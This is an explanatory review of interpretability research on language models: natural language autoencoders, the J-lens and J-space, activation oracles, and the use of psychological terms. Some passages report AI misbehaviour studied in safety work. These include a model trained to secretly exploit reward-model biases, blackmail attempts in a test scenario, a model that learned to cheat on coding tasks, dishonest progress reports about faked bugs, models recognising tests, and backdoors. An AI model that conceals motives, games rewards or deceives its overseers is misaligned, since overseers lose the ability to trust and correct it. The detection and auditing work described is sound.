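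Rephrasing a label had little effect on its simulation or detection score. This is limited evidence that, at the current accuracy of labels, finding a more exact synonym may matter less than which examples the labeller and the judge see.

Some tests also contain clues that have nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the inactive examples and 1.9 in the active ones. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the inactive examples carried, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. When Chen rebuilt the tests without this clue, one of those models scored the same as before, so it had apparently not been using the clue. There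 is no evidence so far that such clues have changed published rankings of SAEs.

A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with the labels swapped between features. Chen found that, on texts without the usual clues, a judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right label and 0.013 when it read another feature's label. The labels therefore carry information, but even with the right label, the predictions account for only about 11% of the variance in the activations.

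Harder test examples can expose labels that are too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes texts in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also has two language models test only each other's labels. McCann proposes comparing pairs of features that are often active together, using only texts in which one is active and the other is not. A label that is equally true of both would score about 0.5, even if it did well on an ordinary detection test. In the invented example of the monitor, such tests could reveal the gap if the missed sessions activate a similar feature.

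### Testing a feature without a label

A label can score poorly because the feature is incoherent or because the labeller failed to describe it. Intruder tests help separate these cases because they need no written description. People see several words that score highly on one feature and one word that does not, and have to pick the odd one out. Given "trout", "salmon", "cod" and "ladder", almost anyone could pick "ladder", even if they would not have thought of the label "fish".

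Researchers used such tests on word embeddings well before the current SAEs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews two of these studies. In the 2012 study, people found the intruder 46% of the time with ordinary word representations and 92% with sparse ones. In the 2015 study, the figures were 57% and 71%. This is good evidence that sparse methods can produce units that people find more coherent, and it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing labels. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose adapted the idea to SAE features, using whole passages of text and having both people and language models judge them.

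An intruder test still requires a judge who can see what the examples have in common. If people find the intruder but every label scores badly, the feature probably matches a human concept that nobody has described well. If people cannot find the intruder, the feature may be a meaningless mixture, or it may track a real distinction that people do not draw. The tests of recurrence and effects that Pierucci and colleagues propose could help to distinguish these two possibilities.

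## How much of a model's internal state can be put into English

Short labels describe one feature at a time, but an activation usually contains dozens of active features. Some newer methods try to put the whole activation into English. One trains a language model to write a few paragraphs about it, and another lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output. Both methods also yield a percentage, but it does not measure the share of a model's internal state that English can express.

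### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained together at Anthropic. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works like an SAE with English text in place of the list of feature strengths. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

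Training reduces the average squared error of the rebuilt activation:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the real activation, z is the verbalizer's text about it, R(z) is the activation rebuilt from that text, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. With h̄ as the average activation, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

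This loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about baking, and both are equally common. If the verbalizer writes "some text" for both, the reconstructor can do no better than guess their average, (0.5, 0.5), so the FVE is 0 even though the description is true. If the verbalizer instead writes "baking" for the dog texts and "dogs" for the baking texts, the reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild both activations perfectly, which gives false descriptions an FVE of 1.

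### Where the readable English comes from

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. In early experiments that went straight to the main training, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write down what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut in order to predict the next word. Claude saw only the passage, not the activation, so its answers were educated guesses. The verbalizer then learned to produce each guess from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the guess.

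The warm start alone gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The finished explanations are still short paragraphs with topic headings, as Claude's guesses were.

During the main training, a KL penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from a reference model, which in this kind of training is usually the model it started as. The penalty grows when the verbalizer is likely to write text that the reference would rarely write. For example, if the reference gives a string of gibberish a probability of one in a million and the verbalizer gives it one in two, writing that string adds the natural logarithm of 500,000, or about 13, to the penalty. The verbalizer can still learn to write such text if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

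The warm start and the penalty have so far kept the text readable, although its quality declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough further training an NLA would probably develop a private code. They looked for signs of one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the text's content rather than its exact wording. But these tests cannot detect the swap in the example above, because a reconstructor that has learned to read "dogs" as baking could probably read "chiens" the same way.

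### Edits, audits and hidden motives

Better evidence comes from changing an explanation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and normally ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When this change was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

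The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The edited explanation also contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely, whatever the model had planned.

Another experiment avoids that problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the model's internal state, without asking for odd numbers. The resulting push to that state made odd answers much more common, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. This suggests that the explanation captured something the model was using to choose its answer.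 The behaviour is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs have also helped explain real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the question mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. This led the researchers to suspect, and later confirm, that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

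A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had taught it to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One such bias was a liking for recipes with chocolate. An automated auditor then had to discover the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

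That is a clear improvement, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, which was trained on invented research papers about these biases. When an explanation mentioned the biases, that information may have come from the verbalizer's training on those papers rather than from the activation. An auditor may not care, since both come from the suspect model, but it makes the explanations weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

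Anthropic also uses NLAs to detect when a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Explanations showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Nobody can check these figures against what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they change in the expected direction. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, and pushing the model's activations towards the idea of being tested raised it. They therefore treat the rate as a way to compare situations, not as a measure of how often the model thinks it is being tested.

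### How accurate the claims are

NLA explanations regularly include false statements about the input. To measure how often, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 break explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each against the text.

| Type of claim | Example | Share that the text supports |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns Korean dynastic records | 64% |
| Named person or thing | It mentions a king called Jungjong | 28% |
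| Specific detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Many of the false claims are close to the truth. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a famous chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect varies too much to be a reliable check on any single claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

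These percentages cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter most to a safety researcher are about what the model is planning or suspects, and no one has measured their accuracy in a comparable way. They might be more accurate than a made-up quotation, since many concern general themes, or less accurate, since the warm start trained the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

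### Starting from false descriptions

Another group of researchers tested how much an NLA depends on those guesses. They trained several versions for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the versions differed only in what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one version, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The main training removed the sentence within 100 of about 780 steps. This makes sense, because a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor and uses up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 steps, fewer than 1% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Training therefore removes some of the bias that a warm start introduces, at least when the bias is useless for reconstruction.

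False descriptions were much harder to remove. For a third version, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to the passage. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored each claim in the finished explanations for 1,000 new passages, from 0 (false of the passage) to 1 (true). The researchers call the true claims plausible, since a claim can be true of the passage without describing what the model computed.

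| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version that started from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training cut the normal version's plausible claims by nearly two-thirds while raising its FVE. In both cases, FVE was a poor guide to whether the text was true.

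The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few accurate words account for most of the FVE. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the last word strongly affects the activation at that point. Given a passage about exercise machines that broke off at "exer", both versions got most of the details wrong but included "exer". Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. If this explanation is right, most of the FVE in these models comes from information that a reader could get from the text.

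The other explanation is that false claims can be informative if they are false in a consistent way, as in the example of dogs and baking. Claude might make up one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about sports reports, and the reconstructor could learn which kind goes with which text. Both explanations could be true at once.

It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the group used 20,000 training documents, while Anthropic used 100,000 for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 produces far more truthful descriptions than any of the Qwen versions, even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with false descriptions on a model of that size.

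### What a good reconstruction shows

A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) shows that a description contains enough information for one particular trained reconstructor to tell an activation apart from most others. This is impressive because the activation is a list of thousands of numbers and the description is only a few paragraphs. But a person reading the same paragraphs may get much less information from them than the reconstructor does, or may be misled. Even a true description may identify the right activation without describing what it does.

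The scores also make the reconstructions seem more accurate than they are. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the variance, so the typical distance between the rebuilt activation and the real one is √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

The 30% left unexplained by an FVE of 0.7 may still be expressible in English. The FVE was still rising when training stopped, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and longer descriptions could contain more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot express it in language. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes it misbehave. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can find it in the activations, but people who found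 it that way could still describe it in English.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that involves no written descriptions and so cannot invent details in the same way. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds the words that an activation generally makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later:

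1. Take a passage and calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one position would change the activations in the final layer, at that position and at every later one. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 passages.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average table, then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final-layer activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary.
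4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols, for an activation h in a given layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all positions t and t′ ≥ t

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W and norm are parts of the model's last step, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the last step directly. That works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers arrange information differently, and the output there is often gibberish.

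The averaging determines which directions the lens can detect. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the later score for "spider" by 4 in one passage, by 2 in another and not at all in a third. The average is 2, so the lens links the direction with "spider". A direction that raises the score by 6 in one passage and lowers it by 6 in another has an average effect of 0, so the lens does not detect it, despite its large effect in both passages.

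In the middle layers, the lens often shows words that are neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" before the model answers 8. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

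### How much of an activation J-space holds

The model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so an unlimited combination of J-lens directions might rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. J-space is the set of activations one can build within these limits. They chose 25 because, for a typical activation, J-lens directions beyond that number improved the reconstruction no more than random directions did.

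In the layers where the lens gives meaningful results, the J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions did. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as less than a tenth of the model's "overall activity", which is easy to misread. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) notes that 10% of the variance is not 10% of the model's dimensions and does not translate directly into an amount of information.

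Variance measures how much a quantity changes, which may have little to do with its effects. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that vary independently. The first is 3 or −3 depending on whether the current token is inside a quotation, and the second is 1 or −1 and determines whether the model answers yes or no. If each number takes its two values equally often, their variances are 9 and 1. A description of only the first number would then have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.9 but be no help in predicting the answer. A description of only the second would be enough to predict every answer, with an FVE of 0.1.

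The same seems to be true of J-space, to a lesser degree. Without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues found directions that represent an unspoken intermediate step, such as "China" in a question about a country that the question does not name. They split each direction into a part inside J-space, which usually held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a part outside. Swapping the inside part for that of another intermediate step, such as a different country, changed the answer to match in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space content fixed, swapping the outside part changed the answer in only 6%, so most of its effect had passed through J-space at a later point.

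An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 still misses 20% of the variance, which is more than J-space holds, so its explanations could in principle leave out everything the model was about to use in its reasoning. The edits to the couplet and the reward suggest that the explanations include some of it, but the FVE alone could not have shown that.

### What the model can do without J-space

To see what the rest of the activation does, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They left in the directions for words the model was about to say, so that it could still answer. Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But with the strongest version of the removal, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step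 fell to nearly zero. The model also became worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing removed, at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve J-space, yet TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was one of the tasks on which the altered Sonnet did worse than Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they cannot predict which tasks will need J-space.

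A model can use the same information both inside and outside J-space. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a Spanish passage, name its language, or name a famous author who wrote in that language. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish.

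Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the directions for numbers had no effect. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65.

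J-space is a poor measure of what English can express. The plain English sentence "This line is 46 characters long" describes something the model was using while J-space contained no trace of it. Most SAE features also lie largely outside J-space, and many of those track grammar or count something, which people can often describe easily. J-space may be what the model itself is ready to put into words, but people who study the model from outside can describe more than that.

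### What a list of words leaves out

Some of the content in J-space is hard to read, too. The lens has one direction for each token, so it can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to connect the two. At some positions, the researchers cannot make sense of the highest-scoring tokens, which may be noise, concepts without a single-token name or something real that they have failed to recognise.

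A model's vocabulary partly determines what the lens can show. In preliminary results, researchers who applied it to Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model, found single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared after ambiguous lines, such as a sentence that might or might not have come from a poem, and suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. A model without such tokens might represent the same thing without the lens being able to show it, much as a fixed list of human labels limits what other methods can report.

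A list of words also lacks grammar. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a fact, a question or a mistake. Chalmers raised the same difficulty with "kill" and "humans". In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a motive and an opportunity to blackmail an executive. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". A reader cannot tell from the list alone whether the model was considering blackmail, recognising a scenario designed to tempt it, or both.

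To test the effect of the second pair of words, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar tokens. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Recognising the test therefore seems to have contributed to the model's good behaviour, though the model still refused in most runs. But removing these directions also makes it harder for the model to write the words, and not having written "this is a test" may change its later reasoning. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of silently recognising the test from the effect of writing it down.

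Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for the J++ lens, an improved version of the lens that removes some of the noise. It sorts activations into groups, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the groups that give poor results. In their tests it revealed unspoken intermediate steps more reliably than the original. But it is still a single table for each layer, and it still produces a list of tokens.

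### Asking an activation a question

Researchers also train language models to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues call these models activation oracles. The training examples come from conversations in which the answer is already known. For instance, a user tells an assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, and the oracle has to work out the topic of that reply from an activation.

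An oracle is more convenient than an NLA when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question can suggest a plausible answer. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether Opus 4.6 thought its user was Russian, a "yes" might have been a guess prompted by the question, whereas the NLA mentioned Russian without such a prompt. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question changed oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The team had trained these oracles on one narrow set of questions, so better training might help.

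| Method | What a reader gets | What the method optimises or measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | A few paragraphs | How well a second model can rebuild the activation | Many false details |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Agreement with answers known from the conversation | The question can prompt a guess |
| J-lens | A ranked list of tokens | The average effect of an activation on later words | No grammar, and no concepts without a token |

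The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical, which rules out using an NLA to read everything a model does during training. The main training of an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. The J-lens requires one calculation per model, and each reading then takes a single multiplication followed by the model's usual last step. A company could therefore use the lens to pick out suspicious passages and an NLA to examine them more closely.

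### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. This includes catching misbehaviour during training and use, and investigating incidents, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

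One reason for the change is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about how it reached a decision. That makes a readable description of its activations more useful, but also harder to check against the model's writing. Lindsey says the concern that written reasoning will reveal less has made it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

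## Describing model internals in the language of human psychology

Reports on model internals often use words such as "deception", "fear" and "planning". These words are easy to understand, but they usually imply more than the experiment measured. A frightened person feels bad, wants to get away from something and stays in that state for a while. A researcher can find a direction for "fear" in a network without evidence of any of this.

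### McDermott's warning

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers were naming parts of AI programs after abilities they hoped the programs had, and he called these names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021) quotes the complaint in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what still has to be shown, and may be the one most misled by the name. McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it performs some part of understanding.

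The essay *Truly Part of You* recounts an example from McDermott. Some programs recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS node contained only its name. McDermott wrote that the link "looks much more dubious" if STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

Unlabelled SAE features are identified by number, which is the kind of neutral name McDermott wanted. Anyone can therefore apply the test to a published finding by replacing a feature's label with its number and checking which claims the evidence still supports. Unlike the HAPPINESS node, a feature has activations and effects that researchers can measure, so a psychological label for it can be right or wrong.

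AI researchers have borrowed words from the study of minds since the field began, including "learning", "neuron" and "attention". In psychology, attention means giving priority to signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing. In a transformer, it is a calculation of how much information to take from each earlier position. Brain scientists have also borrowed computing terms, and describe brains as encoding, storing and retrieving information. This shared vocabulary can make a model and a brain seem more alike than they are.

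Psychological terms can become harmless when applied to machines. For example, people don't take a computer's "memory" to mean that it recalls experiences as a person does. But Mitchell argues that such terms can also mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think, even if experts mean them only as shorthand. Mitchell cites a remark by AlphaGo's lead researcher that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. The remark presumably referred to the program's estimate of its chance of winning.

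### A direction called "blissful"

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character experiencing that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave them one direction per word. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

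To test whether the directions affect the model's choices, researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They used its answers to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. They then added a direction to the activations wherever the prompt described an activity from one half of the list. The "blissful" direction raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

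A direction derived from stories about bliss makes the model choose an activity more often. Calling the direction "blissful" suggests a pleasant feeling that lasts for some time, but Sofroniew and colleagues claim neither the feeling nor its duration. By "functional emotions" they mean patterns of behaviour modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion, which they say do not imply subjective experience. They also found no persistent emotional state in the activations. The directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, although the model could keep track of a character's emotions by attending to earlier tokens. The researchers expect models to represent concepts such as hunger and physical discomfort too, but few people would conclude from a "hunger" direction that the model was hungry.

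The experiment on choices supports a broader word, such as "good", at least as well as "blissful", since the direction may raise an activity's score only because bliss is pleasant. Across the 35 directions tested, a direction's effect closely followed its earlier correlation with the model's choices (r = 0.85), as one would expect if all the directions partly represent how pleasant something is. The earlier correlations also came from prompts that asked "How would you feel about" each activity, which invites emotional language.

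Other descriptions of this kind of research have further implications. Anthropic's public summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that models may develop machinery that "emulates aspects of human psychology, like emotions". A comment by Stanford's Luo Lab proposes "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" for language models, but calls it debatable whether the results can teach us about biological brains. The word "psychiatric" suggests illness and treatment, which the experiments did not study. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* asks whether researchers can locate emotion in a model the way neuroscientists map brain regions. The study used inputs without emotion words so that differences in activation would come from what it calls the emotion mechanism. "Mechanism for emotional expression" would be a more neutral name.

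### "Evil", "deceptive intent" and "damn"

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the method starts from a written description of a familiar trait. Researchers use the description to produce contrasting examples, then extract a direction from the model's activations. Adding the "evil" vector makes a model behave in evil ways, and training data or prompts can strengthen or weaken the vector.

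*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Chen's group could break the "evil" vector down into sparse autoencoder features for "psychological manipulation", "insults" and "conspiracy theories". A model could show one of these without the others, so the list gives an auditor a better idea of what to test than the word "evil", which suggests a single motive, such as a wish to do harm.

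Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens, which lists words that a model is ready to output, to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from documents about cheating and then from practice. Across 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" often ranked in the lens's top ten at the start of this model's replies, but almost never did in a comparison model. One request was for a program to check credit card numbers, and the researchers wrote that the model had a representation of "deceptive intent" as it began to answer.

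The researchers counted words. Describing the result as "intent" adds the claim that the model was about to deceive somebody, but its visible behaviour on these requests gave no sign of that. The words were already common after training on the documents alone, before the model had any practice at cheating, and were most common when the researchers made the reply begin with "I". The model may therefore associate itself with cheating without planning to cheat on a particular request. That would still be a useful warning sign, and the researchers propose using the lens to screen models.

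Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious about another result. They told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a certain concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept nearly always showed up in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also showed up in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before its training as an assistant, but never when the model was told to think about the concept. They tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. They say they have not shown that the failure to suppress the concept caused "damn" to appear, because the instruction itself might have done so. Their data can hardly separate the two explanations, since almost no trials were successful.

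### Why Anthropic's researchers chose "global workspace"

The most ambitious of these terms is "global workspace", which comes from a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of these processes share. The theory is mainly about access consciousness, in which information is available for speech, reasoning and the control of action. Philosophers disagree about how access consciousness relates to subjective experience.

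*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the term "global workspace" because J-space, identified by looking only for what a model could say, turned out to have other properties that theorists associate with conscious access. The model could hold a concept there on request, reason with it and use it for different tasks, while much of its routine processing took place elsewhere. For example, when the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, J-space contained 9 and then 7.

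They do not claim that the model has everything the theory describes in the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate specialised processes, and information passes through its layers once instead of circulating in loops. They also take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Where the comparison with the brain holds

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped work out how brains might implement a global workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery of J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They wrote the commentary after several exchanges with Lindsey, during which Anthropic ran some of the tests they had suggested.

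| Property | Human workspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Report | People can describe its contents | The model can put its contents into words |
| Sharing | Long-range connections spread information across the brain | Many parts of the network read from it and write to it |
| Capacity | Typically 3 or 4 items | About 25 tokens, but perhaps only six distinct ideas |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing | Some signs of the same in later layers |
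| Location | Probably specialised neurons | The same units that do everything else |
| Duration | Loops keep information active | No loops within one pass through the layers |
| Self | A body and lasting memories of events | Neither |

The match on report is weaker evidence than the others, because the lens selects for it. The most important open question is about entry, which the theory calls ignition. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, activity suddenly spreads through much of the brain about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness triggers this only some of the time. Dehaene and Naccache suggested showing a model images of varying contrast to look for a similar jump.

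Later analyses found that ambiguous input stays ambiguous in the early layers, while J-space quickly settles on one interpretation. The model also did somewhat worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache think these results suggest limited capacity, but not necessarily like that of the human workspace. They consider the lack of specialised neurons largely irrelevant to whether a machine can be conscious. They think the lack of loops matters more, although successive layers and the model's rereading of its own output may partly make up for it.

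They draw much stronger conclusions from the match than Anthropic's researchers do. On their theory, being conscious of something simply means that information about it has entered the workspace. A conscious machine would need to make information globally available and also monitor itself. They see clear evidence of global availability in Claude and preliminary signs of self-monitoring, and they expect the supposed further puzzle about experience to disappear. Someone who rejects their theory could accept every measurement and still conclude that a workspace is not enough for consciousness. A rival theory requires feedback from later to earlier stages of processing, which appears to rule out standard transformers.

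Some of the evidence they cite depends on psychological labels that were already in doubt. Their indicators of hidden deliberation include "deceptive intent", which was inferred from a count of words. They also say "damn" appears after the model fails to suppress a thought, but omit the warning that the instruction alone might explain why the word appears.

### Experiments that the term suggested

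The best argument for the term "global workspace" is that it led to experiments that the neutral name "J-space" would probably not have suggested. People need conscious control to hold back an automatic response, so Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test in which the model has to do something similar. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. In one version of the task it then had to name the implied country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the concept of the implied country from the earlier workspace layers had almost no effect when the model had to name that country. When it had to name a different one, the removal made it wrongly give the implied country about five times as often.

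Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say when interrupted should change what it does when uninterrupted. To test this, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted partway through a task. Then, without interrupting it, they asked it for progress reports on 27 tasks in which an agent had faked a software bug. Dishonesty, on a scale from 0 for open admission to 1 for presenting the fake as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. It rose to 0.22 when they removed 176 J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection. Removing the same directions from the original model had no effect.

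These results support what the term "workspace" implies about reasoning and control. They are not evidence that the model is conscious, because someone who thinks no machine can be conscious could predict the same results.

### The Persona Selection Model

Marks and colleagues give a more general defence of psychological language. Under their Persona Selection Model, a language model learns to play many characters, each with beliefs, wants and feelings, because it has to predict human text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose replies users read. On this view, it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, much as readers discuss Hamlet's motives, even though it may be wrong to attribute them to the network itself.

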